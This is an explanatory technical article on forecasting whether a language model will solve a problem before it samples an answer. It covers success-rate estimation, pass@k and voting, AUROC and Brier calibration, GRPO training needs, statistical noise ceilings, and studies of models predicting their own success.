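# Predicting Whether a Language Model Will Solve a Problem Before It Tries

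## What is predicted and how predictions are scored

A large language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it normally draws each token at random from a probability distribution. It can therefore answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. For example, a model given the same algebra problem 50 times might solve it 35 times. Predicting success before sampling means estimating this 70% success rate without generating any answers.

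Such an estimate helps with routing (sending each question to the cheapest model likely to get it right), abstention, dividing computing time between easy and hard problems, and judging an AI agent's ability to recognize when not to act. Model training also needs forecasts because of how one popular training algorithm works. But Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) point out in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* that most research on model confidence has dealt with answers the model has already written, and much less with forecasts made in advance.

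### The success rate

Call the model together with its sampling settings a policy, and one complete answer drawn from it a rollout. The success rate p is the probability that a single rollout on a given problem is correct. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, write it as an expectation:

s(π, q) = E[ 1(parser(a) = y\*) ], with a drawn from π(· | q)

Here q is the question, π the policy, a the sampled answer and y\* the reference answer. The parser is code that extracts the final answer from the text, and 1(·) equals one when the extracted answer matches y\* and zero otherwise.

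Experimenters can't observe p directly, so they estimate it as the fraction of K rollouts that are correct. For example, 35 correct out of 50 gives an estimate of 0.7. Lugoloobi and colleagues used K = 50 for small models but only K = 5 for GPT-OSS-20B, a larger open-weight model from OpenAI, because its rollouts take more compute. Five rollouts can only give estimates of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, so even a perfect predictor of p would have some error, called the noise floor.

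p depends on the policy and the exact wording of the problem, so it does not measure the problem's difficulty alone. Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, translated 3,000 competition mathematics problems from English into nine other languages and sampled five answers to each version. On the held-out test problems, Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, had an average success rate of 0.716 in English and 0.145 in Swahili. The mathematics was the same in both languages, though machine translation may account for some of the gap. p also depends on what else the prompt contains. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) defines p for a question plus the evidence available to the model, so that a forecast can guide the choice between answering now and looking for more information. The same evidence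 can be enough for one model but not for another.

### One problem, several targets

People often use a model in ways that involve more than one random rollout, and "will it solve this?" then becomes a different question.

The simplest variant is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k rollouts is correct. If the rollouts are independent, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a problem with p = 0.3 has a pass@5 of 0.83. To estimate pass@k from n saved rollouts, c of them correct, evaluators calculate the fraction of possible groups of k that contain no correct answer and subtract it from 1. *Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* (2026) gives the formula as pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 correct out of 8, this gives a pass@4 of 0.79. Using the raw fraction 0.25 as p in the first formula gives 0.68, and this method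 underestimates pass@k on average.

Majority vote takes the most frequent answer among several rollouts as the model's answer. Despite the name, the winner needs only more votes than any rival, not more than half. For questions with just two possible answers, Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, works out exactly how accuracy depends on p and the number of votes. Above p = 0.5 more votes help, and below it they hurt. At p = 0.3 the difference between the two rules is already large:

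| Success rate p | Majority of five votes, two possible answers | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

With more than two possible answers, p alone doesn't determine which answer wins the vote. As the number of votes grows, the outcome depends on whether the right answer is more likely than the most common wrong one, a limit that *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) derives from the law of large numbers. Suppose a model gets a problem right 30% of the time. If its mistakes are scattered over dozens of different numbers, a large vote will almost certainly pick the right answer, but if 40% of its rollouts give the same wrong answer, that answer will almost certainly win.

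An average success rate over a whole benchmark is even less informative about voting, because choosing how many votes to take requires p for each problem. Liu gives the example of a set of two-answer questions, 60% with p = 0.8 and the rest with p = 0.3. Accuracy is 0.600 with one vote, 0.624 with three and 0.630 with five. With more votes it falls back towards 0.600, because accuracy on the p = 0.3 questions keeps falling after accuracy on the others has nearly stopped rising.

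Greedy decoding removes randomness by taking the most likely token at every step, so the model either solves the problem or doesn't. This outcome can't be inferred from p, because the most likely token at each step may not lead to the most likely final answer. The difference between greedy and sampled accuracy depends on the model. In *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026), average greedy accuracy was within 1.7 points of sampled accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math, but the two differed by 12 to 18 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which repeated itself endlessly when it could not vary its tokens. A predictor fitted to DeepSeek-R1-Distill's greedy outcomes would therefore reflect the model's tendency to loop as well as its mathematical ability.

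### What "before sampling" means

A forecast counts as made before sampling if the model has produced no answer tokens for the problem. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) uses two conditional probabilities to distinguish such forecasts from judgements made afterwards. Let x be the problem, z the model's written reasoning, ŷ its answer, and c = 1 the event that the answer is correct. A forecast estimates p = P(c = 1 | x), while a judgement estimates P(c = 1 | x, z, ŷ). The forecast is therefore the same for two rollouts on the same problem even if they end differently, in which case the judgement can differ.

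Judging a finished answer is easier than predicting success in advance, at least when the text of the answer is available. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked models for their confidence before and after solving factual, logical and mathematical questions. The later estimate was better in nearly all settings, usually by a modest margin. The improvement was largest in mathematics, where working through the problem reveals the most new information. But in one test with Qwen3-8B, *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) reports that an estimate made in advance took only 25 to 44 milliseconds, while one that had to wait for the answer took tens to hundreds of seconds.

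Other methods fall between these two and use early evidence from the model's own attempts. Some run a few trial rollouts on a problem and then decide whether to run more. Others, like the one in *Selective Rollout* (2026), monitor unfinished attempts and stop those that look uninformative. Both can work well, but they use some of the compute that a forecast is supposed to save.

The rule that a prediction must come before any attempt needs enforcing when the forecaster is the model itself, because the model could solve the problem without showing its work and base its prediction on the result. *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk* (2026) uses a prompt that forbids intermediate steps and requires a single number from 0 to 100, with the reply capped at 256 tokens. Barkan and colleagues went further in their single-step coding experiments. They set the reasoning budget to zero for reasoning models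 (those that write out a long private chain of thought first), since such a model could finish the whole task in its hidden reasoning before stating a probability. The drawback is that those models are tested without their main strength.

Predictors draw on four sources of information:

- The problem text gives clues such as length, vocabulary and topic.
- The model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading the problem, can feed a probe, which is a small classifier or regression trained to predict success from them.
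- The model's stated forecast is the probability it gives when someone asks how likely it is to succeed.
- Records of past attempts show how often this model, or others, solved the same problem or similar ones.

Records can take a lot of compute to collect. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026) chooses training problems without any trial rollouts during training, but its method starts from a table of the untrained model's results on eight attempts at every problem. For 37,970 problems, the table requires about 304,000 rollouts, compared with 32,000 in the largest training run. That much computation is worthwhile only if many later runs can share the table.

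### Ranking well and getting the number right

Suppose a forecaster estimates a model's chances of solving six problems as 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The model then tries each problem once, and the outcomes are 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 and 0, where 1 means solved and 0 means not solved.

Discrimination is how well the forecasts rank solved problems above unsolved ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen solved problem got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen unsolved one. Suppose a forecaster rates three solved and three unsolved problems, which gives nine pairs of one solved and one unsolved problem. It ranks eight pairs correctly, but in the ninth it gives the unsolved problem 0.6 and the solved one 0.5. Its AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average.

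The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, and lower is better. The six squared errors are 0.01, 0.04, 0.36, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average to 0.127.

If a second forecaster moves each of these numbers halfway to 1, they become 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.75, 0.65 and 0.55. The order is the same, so the AUROC is still 8/9. But the average forecast is now 0.77 for a model that solved half the problems, and the Brier score has risen to 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 from answering 0.5 every time. Barkan and colleagues measure overconfidence as the average forecast minus the actual share solved. They found that every model they tested on 1,140 Python tasks was overconfident, although most ranked the tasks better than chance.

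The second forecaster is poorly calibrated, meaning that the predicted probabilities don't match the observed frequencies. With good calibration, about 70% of the problems given a forecast of 0.7 are solved. Expected calibration error, a common summary measure, groups forecasts into bins and averages the gap between the mean forecast and the actual success rate in each bin, weighted by the number of forecasts in the bin. Calibration isn't useful on its own, because a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing which problems are hard. Someone who answers 0.5 to all six questions above is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of only 0.5.

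The Brier score combines ranking and calibration, so a better score can come from an improvement in either. Paganelli and colleagues separated the two. They trained a probe on English problems, used it on the other nine languages, and then passed its outputs through a fitted curve that always rises, so the ranking within any one language could not change. AUROC stayed at 0.729, while the Brier score improved from 0.213 to 0.208 and the expected calibration error from 0.125 to 0.099. A modest amount of data can often fix this kind of miscalibration, but fixing a poor ranking requires a better predictor.

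Which quality matters depends on the decision the prediction is used for. A ranking is enough to pick the hundred problems a model is most likely to fail. A router that weighs two models' chances of success against their prices needs the probabilities themselves, and 0.7 must mean the same chance of success for both models.

These scores treat each attempt as a success or a failure. When experimenters have several rollouts per problem, they can also compare the forecasts with measured success rates. Suppose the same six problems had measured rates of 1.0, 0.7, 0.4, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.0. The Spearman correlation compares the ranking of problems by forecast with their ranking by measured rate. It is 1 when the order is identical and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. Here one neighbouring pair has swapped places, and the correlation is 0.94. The mean absolute error is the average gap between forecast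 and measured rate, here 0.12. The overconfident forecaster has the same Spearman correlation but a mean absolute error of 0.30. A study that reports only AUROC or Spearman correlation therefore doesn't establish whether its predicted probabilities are close to the actual success rates.

### Why training needs forecasts

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model samples answers, the checker marks each one 1 or 0, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct answers likelier. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the version behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, samples a group of G rollouts for each problem and scores every rollout against its own group. The score, or advantage, of rollout i is

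A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

When two of eight answers are correct, each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the correct rollouts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem. Generating these groups still takes as much compute as generating any other.

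A group is mixed, with at least one right and one wrong answer, with probability

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

The two subtracted terms are the chances that all the attempts are right and that all are wrong. The expression peaks at p = 0.5, where a group of eight is mixed 99% of the time. The peak is very flat. *DRIFT* (2026) puts the chance of a mixed group at 83.2% or more for any p between 0.2 and 0.8, and *Follow the Mixed Groups* (Duncun, Ellison and colleagues, 2026) notes that it stays above one half from roughly 0.08 to 0.92. It falls sharply near the ends, to 34% at p = 0.05 and 8% at p = 0.01.

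*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that the size of the update from a mixed group scales with the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is √(k(G − k))/G when k of the G answers are correct. The update is largest when half the answers are correct. A group with one correct answer in eight still produces an update about two thirds that size, so problems well away from p = 0.5 remain worth training on.

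Uninformative groups, in which every answer gets the same score, are common. Before training, Koyluoglu gave Qwen3-1.7B eight attempts at each problem in a standard mathematics collection, and the model got either none or all eight right on 51.4% of the problems. In a single training run with groups of eight, *EP-GRPO* (2026) found uninformative groups in 58.77% of 16,882 steps, with the share rising from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late in it. Dynamic sampling keeps the training batch full by generating answers to more problems than the trainer needs and discarding the uninformative groups, but it spends compute on the discarded answers. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompt Difficulty Be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning*, instead estimate each problem's success rate from the results of earlier training steps and use the estimates to choose problems before generating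 any answers.

How accurate such an estimate must be depends on the shape of the formula. Mistaking p = 0.4 for 0.5 hardly matters to a trainer, but mistaking 0.01 for 0.1 means expecting a mixed group 57% of the time and getting one 8% of the time, even though an error of that size would add little to the mean absolute error. The forecasts also have to account for policy drift, the change in success rates caused by training, because a problem with p = 0.01 this week may be at 0.1 after a few hundred updates.

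## Limits that chance puts on any predictor

Even a predictor given the exact success rate for every problem would be wrong about many individual attempts. If a model's success rate on a problem is p = 0.7, it fails three attempts in ten on average, and the problem's text doesn't determine which ones. The predictor's score would depend on how the success rates are spread across the problems, and for some spreads even the best possible score looks poor.

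### The best possible scores

The lowest possible Brier score on a set of problems is the average of p(1 − p), written E[p(1 − p)], where p is the model's probability of solving a given problem. If the forecast is exactly p, the squared error is (1 − p)² when the model succeeds, which happens with probability p, and p² when it fails. The average error for that problem is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). If success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the lowest possible score is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

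For AUROC, suppose again that success rates are spread evenly and the model tries each problem once. A problem with p = 0.8 is four times as likely to end up among the solved ones as a problem with p = 0.2, so the solved problems have density 2p and the unsolved ones 2(1 − p). A solved problem with rate p outranks a randomly chosen unsolved one with probability 2p − p², the integral of 2(1 − q) from 0 to p. Averaging over the solved problems gives

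∫ 2p(2p − p²) dp = 4/3 − 1/2 = 5/6

The same reasoning works for any spread of success rates. If μ is the average rate and D is the average gap between the rates of two randomly chosen problems, the best possible AUROC is 1/2 + D / (4μ(1 − μ)).

| Success rates in the set | Best AUROC | Best Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| Spread evenly from 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.229 |
| Half 0.25, half 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.188 |
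| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.83 | 0.167 |
| Half 0, half 1 | 1.00 | 0.000 |

All five sets have an average success rate of 0.5, so always predicting 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25 on each. Paganelli and colleagues use the two-group case in the middle row to show that a probe with exactly the right probabilities can have an AUROC of only 0.75. The second row shows that if someone training a model has already discarded the problems it nearly always or nearly never solves, no predictor can rank single attempts on the rest with an AUROC much above 0.67.

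Medical statisticians have the same problem with scores that estimate a patient's risk of a stroke or heart attack. In *Risk prediction for individual patients and the pitfalls of selecting an optimal prediction model*, Van Dalen (2026) simulated 100,000 people at a time, gave each a risk, and drew the outcomes from exactly those risks. With evenly spread risks, the AUROC was 0.83 and the Brier score 0.17, matching the derivation. With risks bell-shaped around 0.5, the AUROC was only 0.67, which researchers often call poor or moderate. With risks concentrated near 0 and 1, it reached 0.93. Van Dalen concludes that risk scores should be judged on calibration instead. That goes too far for success forecasts, because a constant forecast can be perfectly calibrated. Comparing the AUROC with its ceiling is more informative.

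More rollouts per problem make the measured AUROC steadier, but they don't raise its ceiling if each one still counts as a separate success or failure. Changing the target can raise the ceiling. A greedy answer involves no sampling, so in principle a predictor could get every outcome right, although a higher ceiling doesn't help a predictor that is far below it. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that the lack of sampling explains why their probe for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had an AUROC of 0.84 on greedy outcomes but 0.76 on majority votes of five. Their other models don't support this explanation. The two scores were almost equal for the 7B version, and for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B the greedy score was much lower, at 0.68 against 0.85.

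### What real success rates look like

Statisticians often describe a spread of probabilities with a Beta distribution. This section describes that distribution by its mean, μ, and the sum of its two parameters, v. A large v clusters the success rates around the mean, v = 2 with μ = 0.5 spreads them evenly between 0 and 1, and a small v puts most of them near 0 or 1. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) uses the same family of distributions to explain how pass@k grows with k over a whole benchmark. It derives that, for large k, the negative logarithm of average pass@k shrinks as a power of k, with an exponent equal to the first Beta parameter.

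Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared Beta distributions with question-level results from many models and found that v = 1 fits well. Better models tended to have smaller v, so their questions divided more sharply into those they nearly always solve and those they nearly always fail. Wang pooled models of similar accuracy, which averages out some of the differences between them, so v for a single model may be even lower. A model that guesses on a four-option multiple-choice test is an exception, because it has p = 0.25 on every question, and no predictor can then beat an AUROC of 0.5.

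If v is about 1, the ceilings are high. With v = 1 and a mean of 0.5, a perfect predictor would have an AUROC of 0.91 and a Brier score of 0.125. With a mean of 0.92, its AUROC would be 0.97 if v = 1 but only 0.85 if v = 5. An AUROC of 0.7 on an ordinary mathematics benchmark therefore probably leaves a lot of room for improvement.

### How few rollouts weaken correlations

Many studies compare forecasts with measured success rates instead of single outcomes. The measured rate is p plus a chance error, which averages zero and has variance p(1 − p)/K when there are K rollouts. Across the whole set of problems, the variance of the measured rates is

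Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]/K

The forecast comes before the rollouts, so it has no connection with the chance errors, and its covariance with the measured rates is the same as its covariance with p. Only the spread of the measured rates has grown. A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so

observed correlation = true correlation × √( Var(p) / (Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]/K) )

For a Beta distribution with mean μ, Var(p) is μ(1 − μ)/(v + 1) and E[p(1 − p)] is μ(1 − μ)v/(v + 1). The factor μ(1 − μ) cancels, so the ratio under the square root becomes K/(K + v). When K equals v, half of the variance in the measured rates is noise.

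For example, suppose a strong model has a mean success rate of 0.92, with v = 5 and five rollouts per problem. Var(p) and E[p(1 − p)]/5 are both 0.0123, so Var(p) is half the variance of the measured success rate, and a perfect predictor would show a correlation of about 0.71. Given Wang's results, v = 5 is pessimistic for such a model, and v = 1 would give 0.91.

| Rollouts per problem | Ceiling if v = 1 | Ceiling if v = 2 | Ceiling if v = 5 |
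|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Correlations measured with different numbers of rollouts are therefore not directly comparable. Lugoloobi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.64 with 50 rollouts for probes on two Qwen2.5-Math models, and 0.58 with five rollouts for GPT-OSS-20B at its low reasoning setting. Dividing each correlation by its ceiling for v = 1 removes most of the apparent difference, giving 0.65 and 0.64.

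The formula is exact for Pearson correlation, which uses the values themselves, but only approximate for the rank-based Spearman correlation that Lugoloobi and colleagues report. The approximation is worst when many problems have the same measured rate. A probe gives nearly every problem a different number, but if a strong model solves most problems five times out of five, those problems can't be ranked against each other by their measured rates. If a share f of the problems is tied, the Spearman correlation can't exceed √(1 − f³), even if the probe puts everything else in the right order. This limit is 0.94 when half the problems are tied, 0.70 at 80% and 0.52 at 90%. For the strong model with v = 1, about 83% of problems would get five out of five, so the limit is 0.66, compared with 0.91 for Pearson correlation.

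Ties in measured success complicate a result about probes from Lugoloobi and colleagues. As they raised the reasoning setting of GPT-OSS-20B from low to medium to high, the probe's Spearman correlation with measured success fell from 0.58 to 0.50 to 0.40. They conclude that longer reasoning makes the model's own success harder to read from its activations. But the model also got better while the number of rollouts stayed at five, so more problems probably tied at the highest measured success rate, which could explain part of the drop.

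The simple baselines in the same experiment also support this. A predictor that used only the words of the question fell from 0.42 to 0.25, and one that used only its length fell from 0.30 to 0.19. The questions were the same, and these falls are proportionally at least as large as the probe's. Either the ceiling fell for every predictor, or success at high reasoning depends less on anything visible in the question. Noise can't fully explain the low scores, because on the same labels at the high setting a small neural network scored only 0.11, well below the linear probe's 0.40. Measuring how much of the fall is real would take many more rollouts per problem.

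### The noise floor between two measurements

Now suppose that an experimenter measures the same unchanged model twice, with eight fresh rollouts per problem each time. Each measured rate has variance p(1 − p)/8, and the variances of independent errors add, so the expected squared difference between the two is

2p(1 − p)/8

If a model's success rate on a problem is measured twice, each time from eight independent rollouts, the expected squared difference between the two measurements is at most 0.0625, reached when the true success rate p is 0.5. At p = 0.5, the average absolute difference is about 0.20, or more than one and a half rollouts out of eight. Across problems whose true success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average absolute difference is about 0.15.

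Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *DARE*, used such a comparison as a baseline for methods that estimate difficulty during training. They reported that two independent runs of the current model differed by about 0.17, which is between the two theoretical values. Every existing method they tested had a mean absolute error above 0.25.

The baseline of 0.17 in *DARE* is the right one for a method that reuses the results of eight earlier rollouts, because both sides of the comparison are then noisy. A perfect predictor would do better because it would output p, the model's true chance of solving the problem, so only the eight rollouts used for checking would add noise. At p = 0.5, its mean absolute error would be 0.14 instead of 0.20, and in general the minimum error is lower by a factor of roughly √2. On the problems in *DARE*, that suggests a minimum of about 0.12, so the older methods had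 more room for improvement than a comparison with 0.17 implies.

Noise floors differ between experiments. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient RLVR Scheduling via Graph-Structured Online Difficulty Estimation*, tested the compute-heavy method of sampling new answers before every training step and compared its estimates with eight further rollouts. The mean absolute error over the full run was 0.055 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 0.045 for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, about a third or less of the figure in *DARE*. The most likely explanation is that most of their problems had success rates close to 0 or 1, where repeated measurements nearly always agree. At a success rate of 0.02, for example, two sets of eight rollouts differ by less than 0.04 on average. An error of 0.15 would be close to the best possible on the problems in *DARE*, but about three times the error of fresh sampling in this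 experiment.

Small samples also produce misleading extremes. Liu and colleagues point out that four tosses of a fair coin come up all heads or all tails 12.5% of the time. A problem with p = 0.5 is ideal for training, but after four rollouts it would look trivial or hopeless just as often.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) notes that labels based on even 256 attempts don't settle whether a model can solve a problem at all. If a model has a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has about a 40% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, so two evaluations of the same model would disagree on the label nearly half the time.

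### Three causes of error

Let f be the forecast for a problem and p̂ the success rate measured from K rollouts. The average squared gap between them splits into two parts:

E[(p̂ − f)²] = E[p(1 − p)]/K + E[(p − f)²]

With K = 1, the left side is the Brier score, and E[p(1 − p)] is the part due to chance in the outcome. With larger K, the same randomness appears as noise in the labels, and more rollouts reduce it. E[(p − f)²] is the predictor's own error, the only part that a better predictor can reduce. It comes from information the predictor lacks or uses badly.

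The chance in a single outcome is irreducible only for a given policy, meaning a model and its sampling settings. Lowering the sampling temperature makes a model's answers less varied and can push success rates towards 0 and 1. Wang compared pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. At a temperature of 0.8, random variation between answers added more noise than differences between questions. At 0.2 the reverse was true, though the total noise was about the same. A forecaster might therefore score better at the lower temperature without having improved.

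Label noise does less harm in training a predictor than in testing one. The chance errors average out to zero, so a regression fitted to enough problems approaches the right probabilities even with few rollouts per problem. Adding problems to the test set, however, does not remove the noise from the reported score.

It can be hard to separate these parts using only a published score. For Qwen3-4B on the nine translated versions of their test problems, Paganelli and colleagues report an average Brier score of 0.183 for probes trained in the same language as the test. Forecasting the average success rate in each language for every problem in that language would score about 0.226. If v = 1, chance accounts for 0.113 of the probes' score, and they have made only about 40% of the possible improvement over that baseline. If v = 4, chance accounts for 0.181, and the probes are almost perfect.

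With K ≥ 2 rollouts per problem, we can estimate the floor. The average of p̂(1 − p̂) is too small by a factor of (K − 1)/K, so multiplying it by K/(K − 1) gives an unbiased estimate of E[p(1 − p)]. Subtracting that from the total variance μ(1 − μ) gives an estimate of Var(p), which we can use to calculate the correlation ceiling. The correction is important when K is small. Wang tested a similar correction for differences between two models on a set of competition mathematics problems, using five answers per question. Without it, the estimated spread of the true differences was still off by about 70% with 2,000 resampled questions.

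Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, divide the sources of error more finely for classifiers that may decline to answer. They compare a classifier with an ideal one that answers all the questions it would get right before any it would get wrong, and bound the gap by the sum of five terms: unavoidable randomness in the labels, limits of the model, errors in ranking, sampling noise from a finite test set, and a remainder for imperfect training and changes in the data. Rescaling the confidence scores without reordering them does little to close the gap.

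Their ideal classifier is a stricter standard than a perfect predictor of p, the model's success rate on a problem. Suppose success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A model that answers only the half of the problems with the highest p will be right 75% of the time. With the ideal classifier it would be right every time, because the classifier would correctly predict the outcome of each attempt. No forecast could close that 25-point gap for a language model that samples its answers.

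### Whether forecasting can be cheaper than solving

These limits don't determine how much computation a good forecast needs. If a model guesses at random on yes-or-no questions, p = 0.5 for all of them, and a forecaster can give that probability with almost no computation, without reading the question. But if a model always answers "yes", it is right exactly when the true answer is "yes", so forecasting its success is the same task as solving the problem. There can therefore be no general guarantee that forecasting takes less computation than solving, and any reduction has to come from regularities in how a particular model fails.

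The closest theoretical result is in *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and Karan, 2025), which covers predictors that output a probability for each possible label. Those probabilities already imply an estimate of the predictor's own error; a 50–50 prediction, for example, implies that it will often be wrong. The paper analyzes when a separate program, the loss predictor, can improve on that estimate.

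Their answer involves multicalibration, which requires predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies both on average and within every subgroup that a given class of tests can identify. They prove that any loss predictor that beats the self-estimate reveals a subgroup where multicalibration fails, and that any such failure can be used to build a better loss predictor. Finding a useful loss predictor is therefore as hard as checking for multicalibration. In their experiments, loss predictors worked better on models with larger multicalibration errors.

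By analogy, an outside forecaster can improve on a language model's own forecast only where that forecast is wrong in a systematic, detectable way. But the theorem compares a loss predictor with the predictor's own estimate, and doesn't account for the computation needed to produce an answer. A language model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning may also have no usable estimate of its success before it starts. Experiments are needed to measure how good its forecasts are at that point.

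## Asking models to forecast their own success

Researchers can train a model to forecast its own success or simply ask it for a forecast. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained a model to read a question and output P(IK), the "probability that I know" the answer, before writing anything. P(IK) estimates the success rate p. Most later studies ask the model to state a percentage, and since 2025 they have increasingly done so for long agent tasks.

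### Training a model to output P(IK)

Kadavath and colleagues added a value head to the model, an extra output that gives one probability at the last token of the question. For training data, they sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the training set contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", which pushes the output towards two thirds. They trained the head together with the whole model, whereas a probe leaves the model unchanged. They also tried having the model state a percentage in words, but dropped this after early experiments showed no major gains.

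They first trained a 52-billion-parameter model only on trivia questions and tested it on other kinds of question. They then repeated the training, adding arithmetic, Python functions and LAMBADA (guessing the last word of a passage). Neither training run included GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four kinds | Brier score, trained on four kinds |
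|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| LAMBADA | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| GSM8K | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.12 |

These AUROCs measure how well P(IK) separates questions the model gets right more than half the time from the rest. Thirty answers per question are enough to determine most of those labels, so the highest achievable AUROC is close to 1, and the figures aren't comparable with AUROCs for predicting single attempts.

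The model's rankings transferred better than its probabilities. After training on trivia alone, it ranked arithmetic problems very well, but its Brier score on them was more than four times as high as when the training data included arithmetic. On LAMBADA it gave low probabilities to almost everything and had a Brier score of 0.43, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 0.5. Most of these errors on new kinds of question came from underconfidence. Training on four kinds of question improved calibration on GSM8K but made the model overconfident there instead of underconfident.

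P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt, although the training questions came without any. For a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, P(IK) was 18%. It was 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho hall of fame came before the question. On GSM8K problems, P(IK) rose as the model saw more of a correct hint and fell when the hint came from a different problem. Hints containing wrong reasoning also raised P(IK), but less than correct ones did.

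These results don't prove that the model knows about itself in particular. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that it could be learning how hard a question is in general. Other work gives some reason to suspect this. For example, *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), which studies traits such as sycophancy as well as capability, reports that frontier models' predictions fit smaller models' behaviour about as well as they fit the models' own. The distinction matters less to a user who only wants to know whether the model will succeed, provided the forecast is accurate.

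### Forecasts for single coding tasks

Barkan and colleagues asked models to state their forecasts in words, without any extra training. In their first experiment, they showed each model one of 1,140 Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark and asked for the probability that it would solve the task in a single attempt. They told the model not to solve the problem yet and warned that a later failure would be "a very costly mistake". The model then tried the task in a separate conversation.

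All the Llama, GPT and Claude models tested were overconfident despite the warning. Within the Claude family, overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose, and AUROC appeared to improve. The Llama and GPT models showed neither trend. However, most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

A model can become less overconfident without getting better at predicting which tasks it will fail. If it forecasts 90% for every task, its overconfidence will fall as it gets better at the tasks. The improving AUROC of the Claude models is better evidence that their forecasts became more informative.

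### Nine contracts in a row

The second experiment tested whether models learn from their failures and whether they act on their forecasts. A model received nine contracts, one after another, and could accept or decline each. Each contract was a BigCodeBench task that paid $1 for a correct solution and cost $1 for a wrong one. Before each decision, the model stated its chance of success. Its earlier decisions, code, results and running profit stayed in the conversation, and the instructions told it to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

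Barkan and colleagues built the contracts from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. Nine contracts, each from one group or the other, can come in 2⁹ = 512 orders, and they ran all 512. Half the contracts were therefore ones the model could fulfil. If it accepts a share a of those and a share b of the others, its expected profit per contract is

(a − b)/2 dollars

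Accepting everything earns nothing on average, and so does declining everything. Perfect forecasts would earn $0.50 per contract.

GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept fewer contracts. By the fifth, it was accepting about half the time, and its profit rose. Its average forecast fell only somewhat, and its AUROC did not improve, so it had not become better at predicting which contracts it would complete successfully.

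An overconfident model can still make money if its forecasts are higher for the contracts it can fulfil. Suppose it forecasts 95% for most contracts it can fulfil and 85% for most of those it can't. If it accepts every contract with a forecast above 80%, it takes nearly all of them and earns about nothing, but if it raises the threshold to 90%, it makes a profit.

The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract, again with only slight gains in AUROC. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models, despite being larger. For several smaller models, AUROC got worse with experience. At the end, every model's average forecast of its chance of success was still above 50%, although half of the contracts had been too hard for it throughout.

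Ranking the tasks is easier here than in the first experiment because Barkan and colleagues left out every task that some models solved and others failed. A forecaster could earn the full $0.50 just by recognizing which tasks are hard for language models in general. The profits are therefore weak evidence about whether a model can predict its own particular weaknesses.

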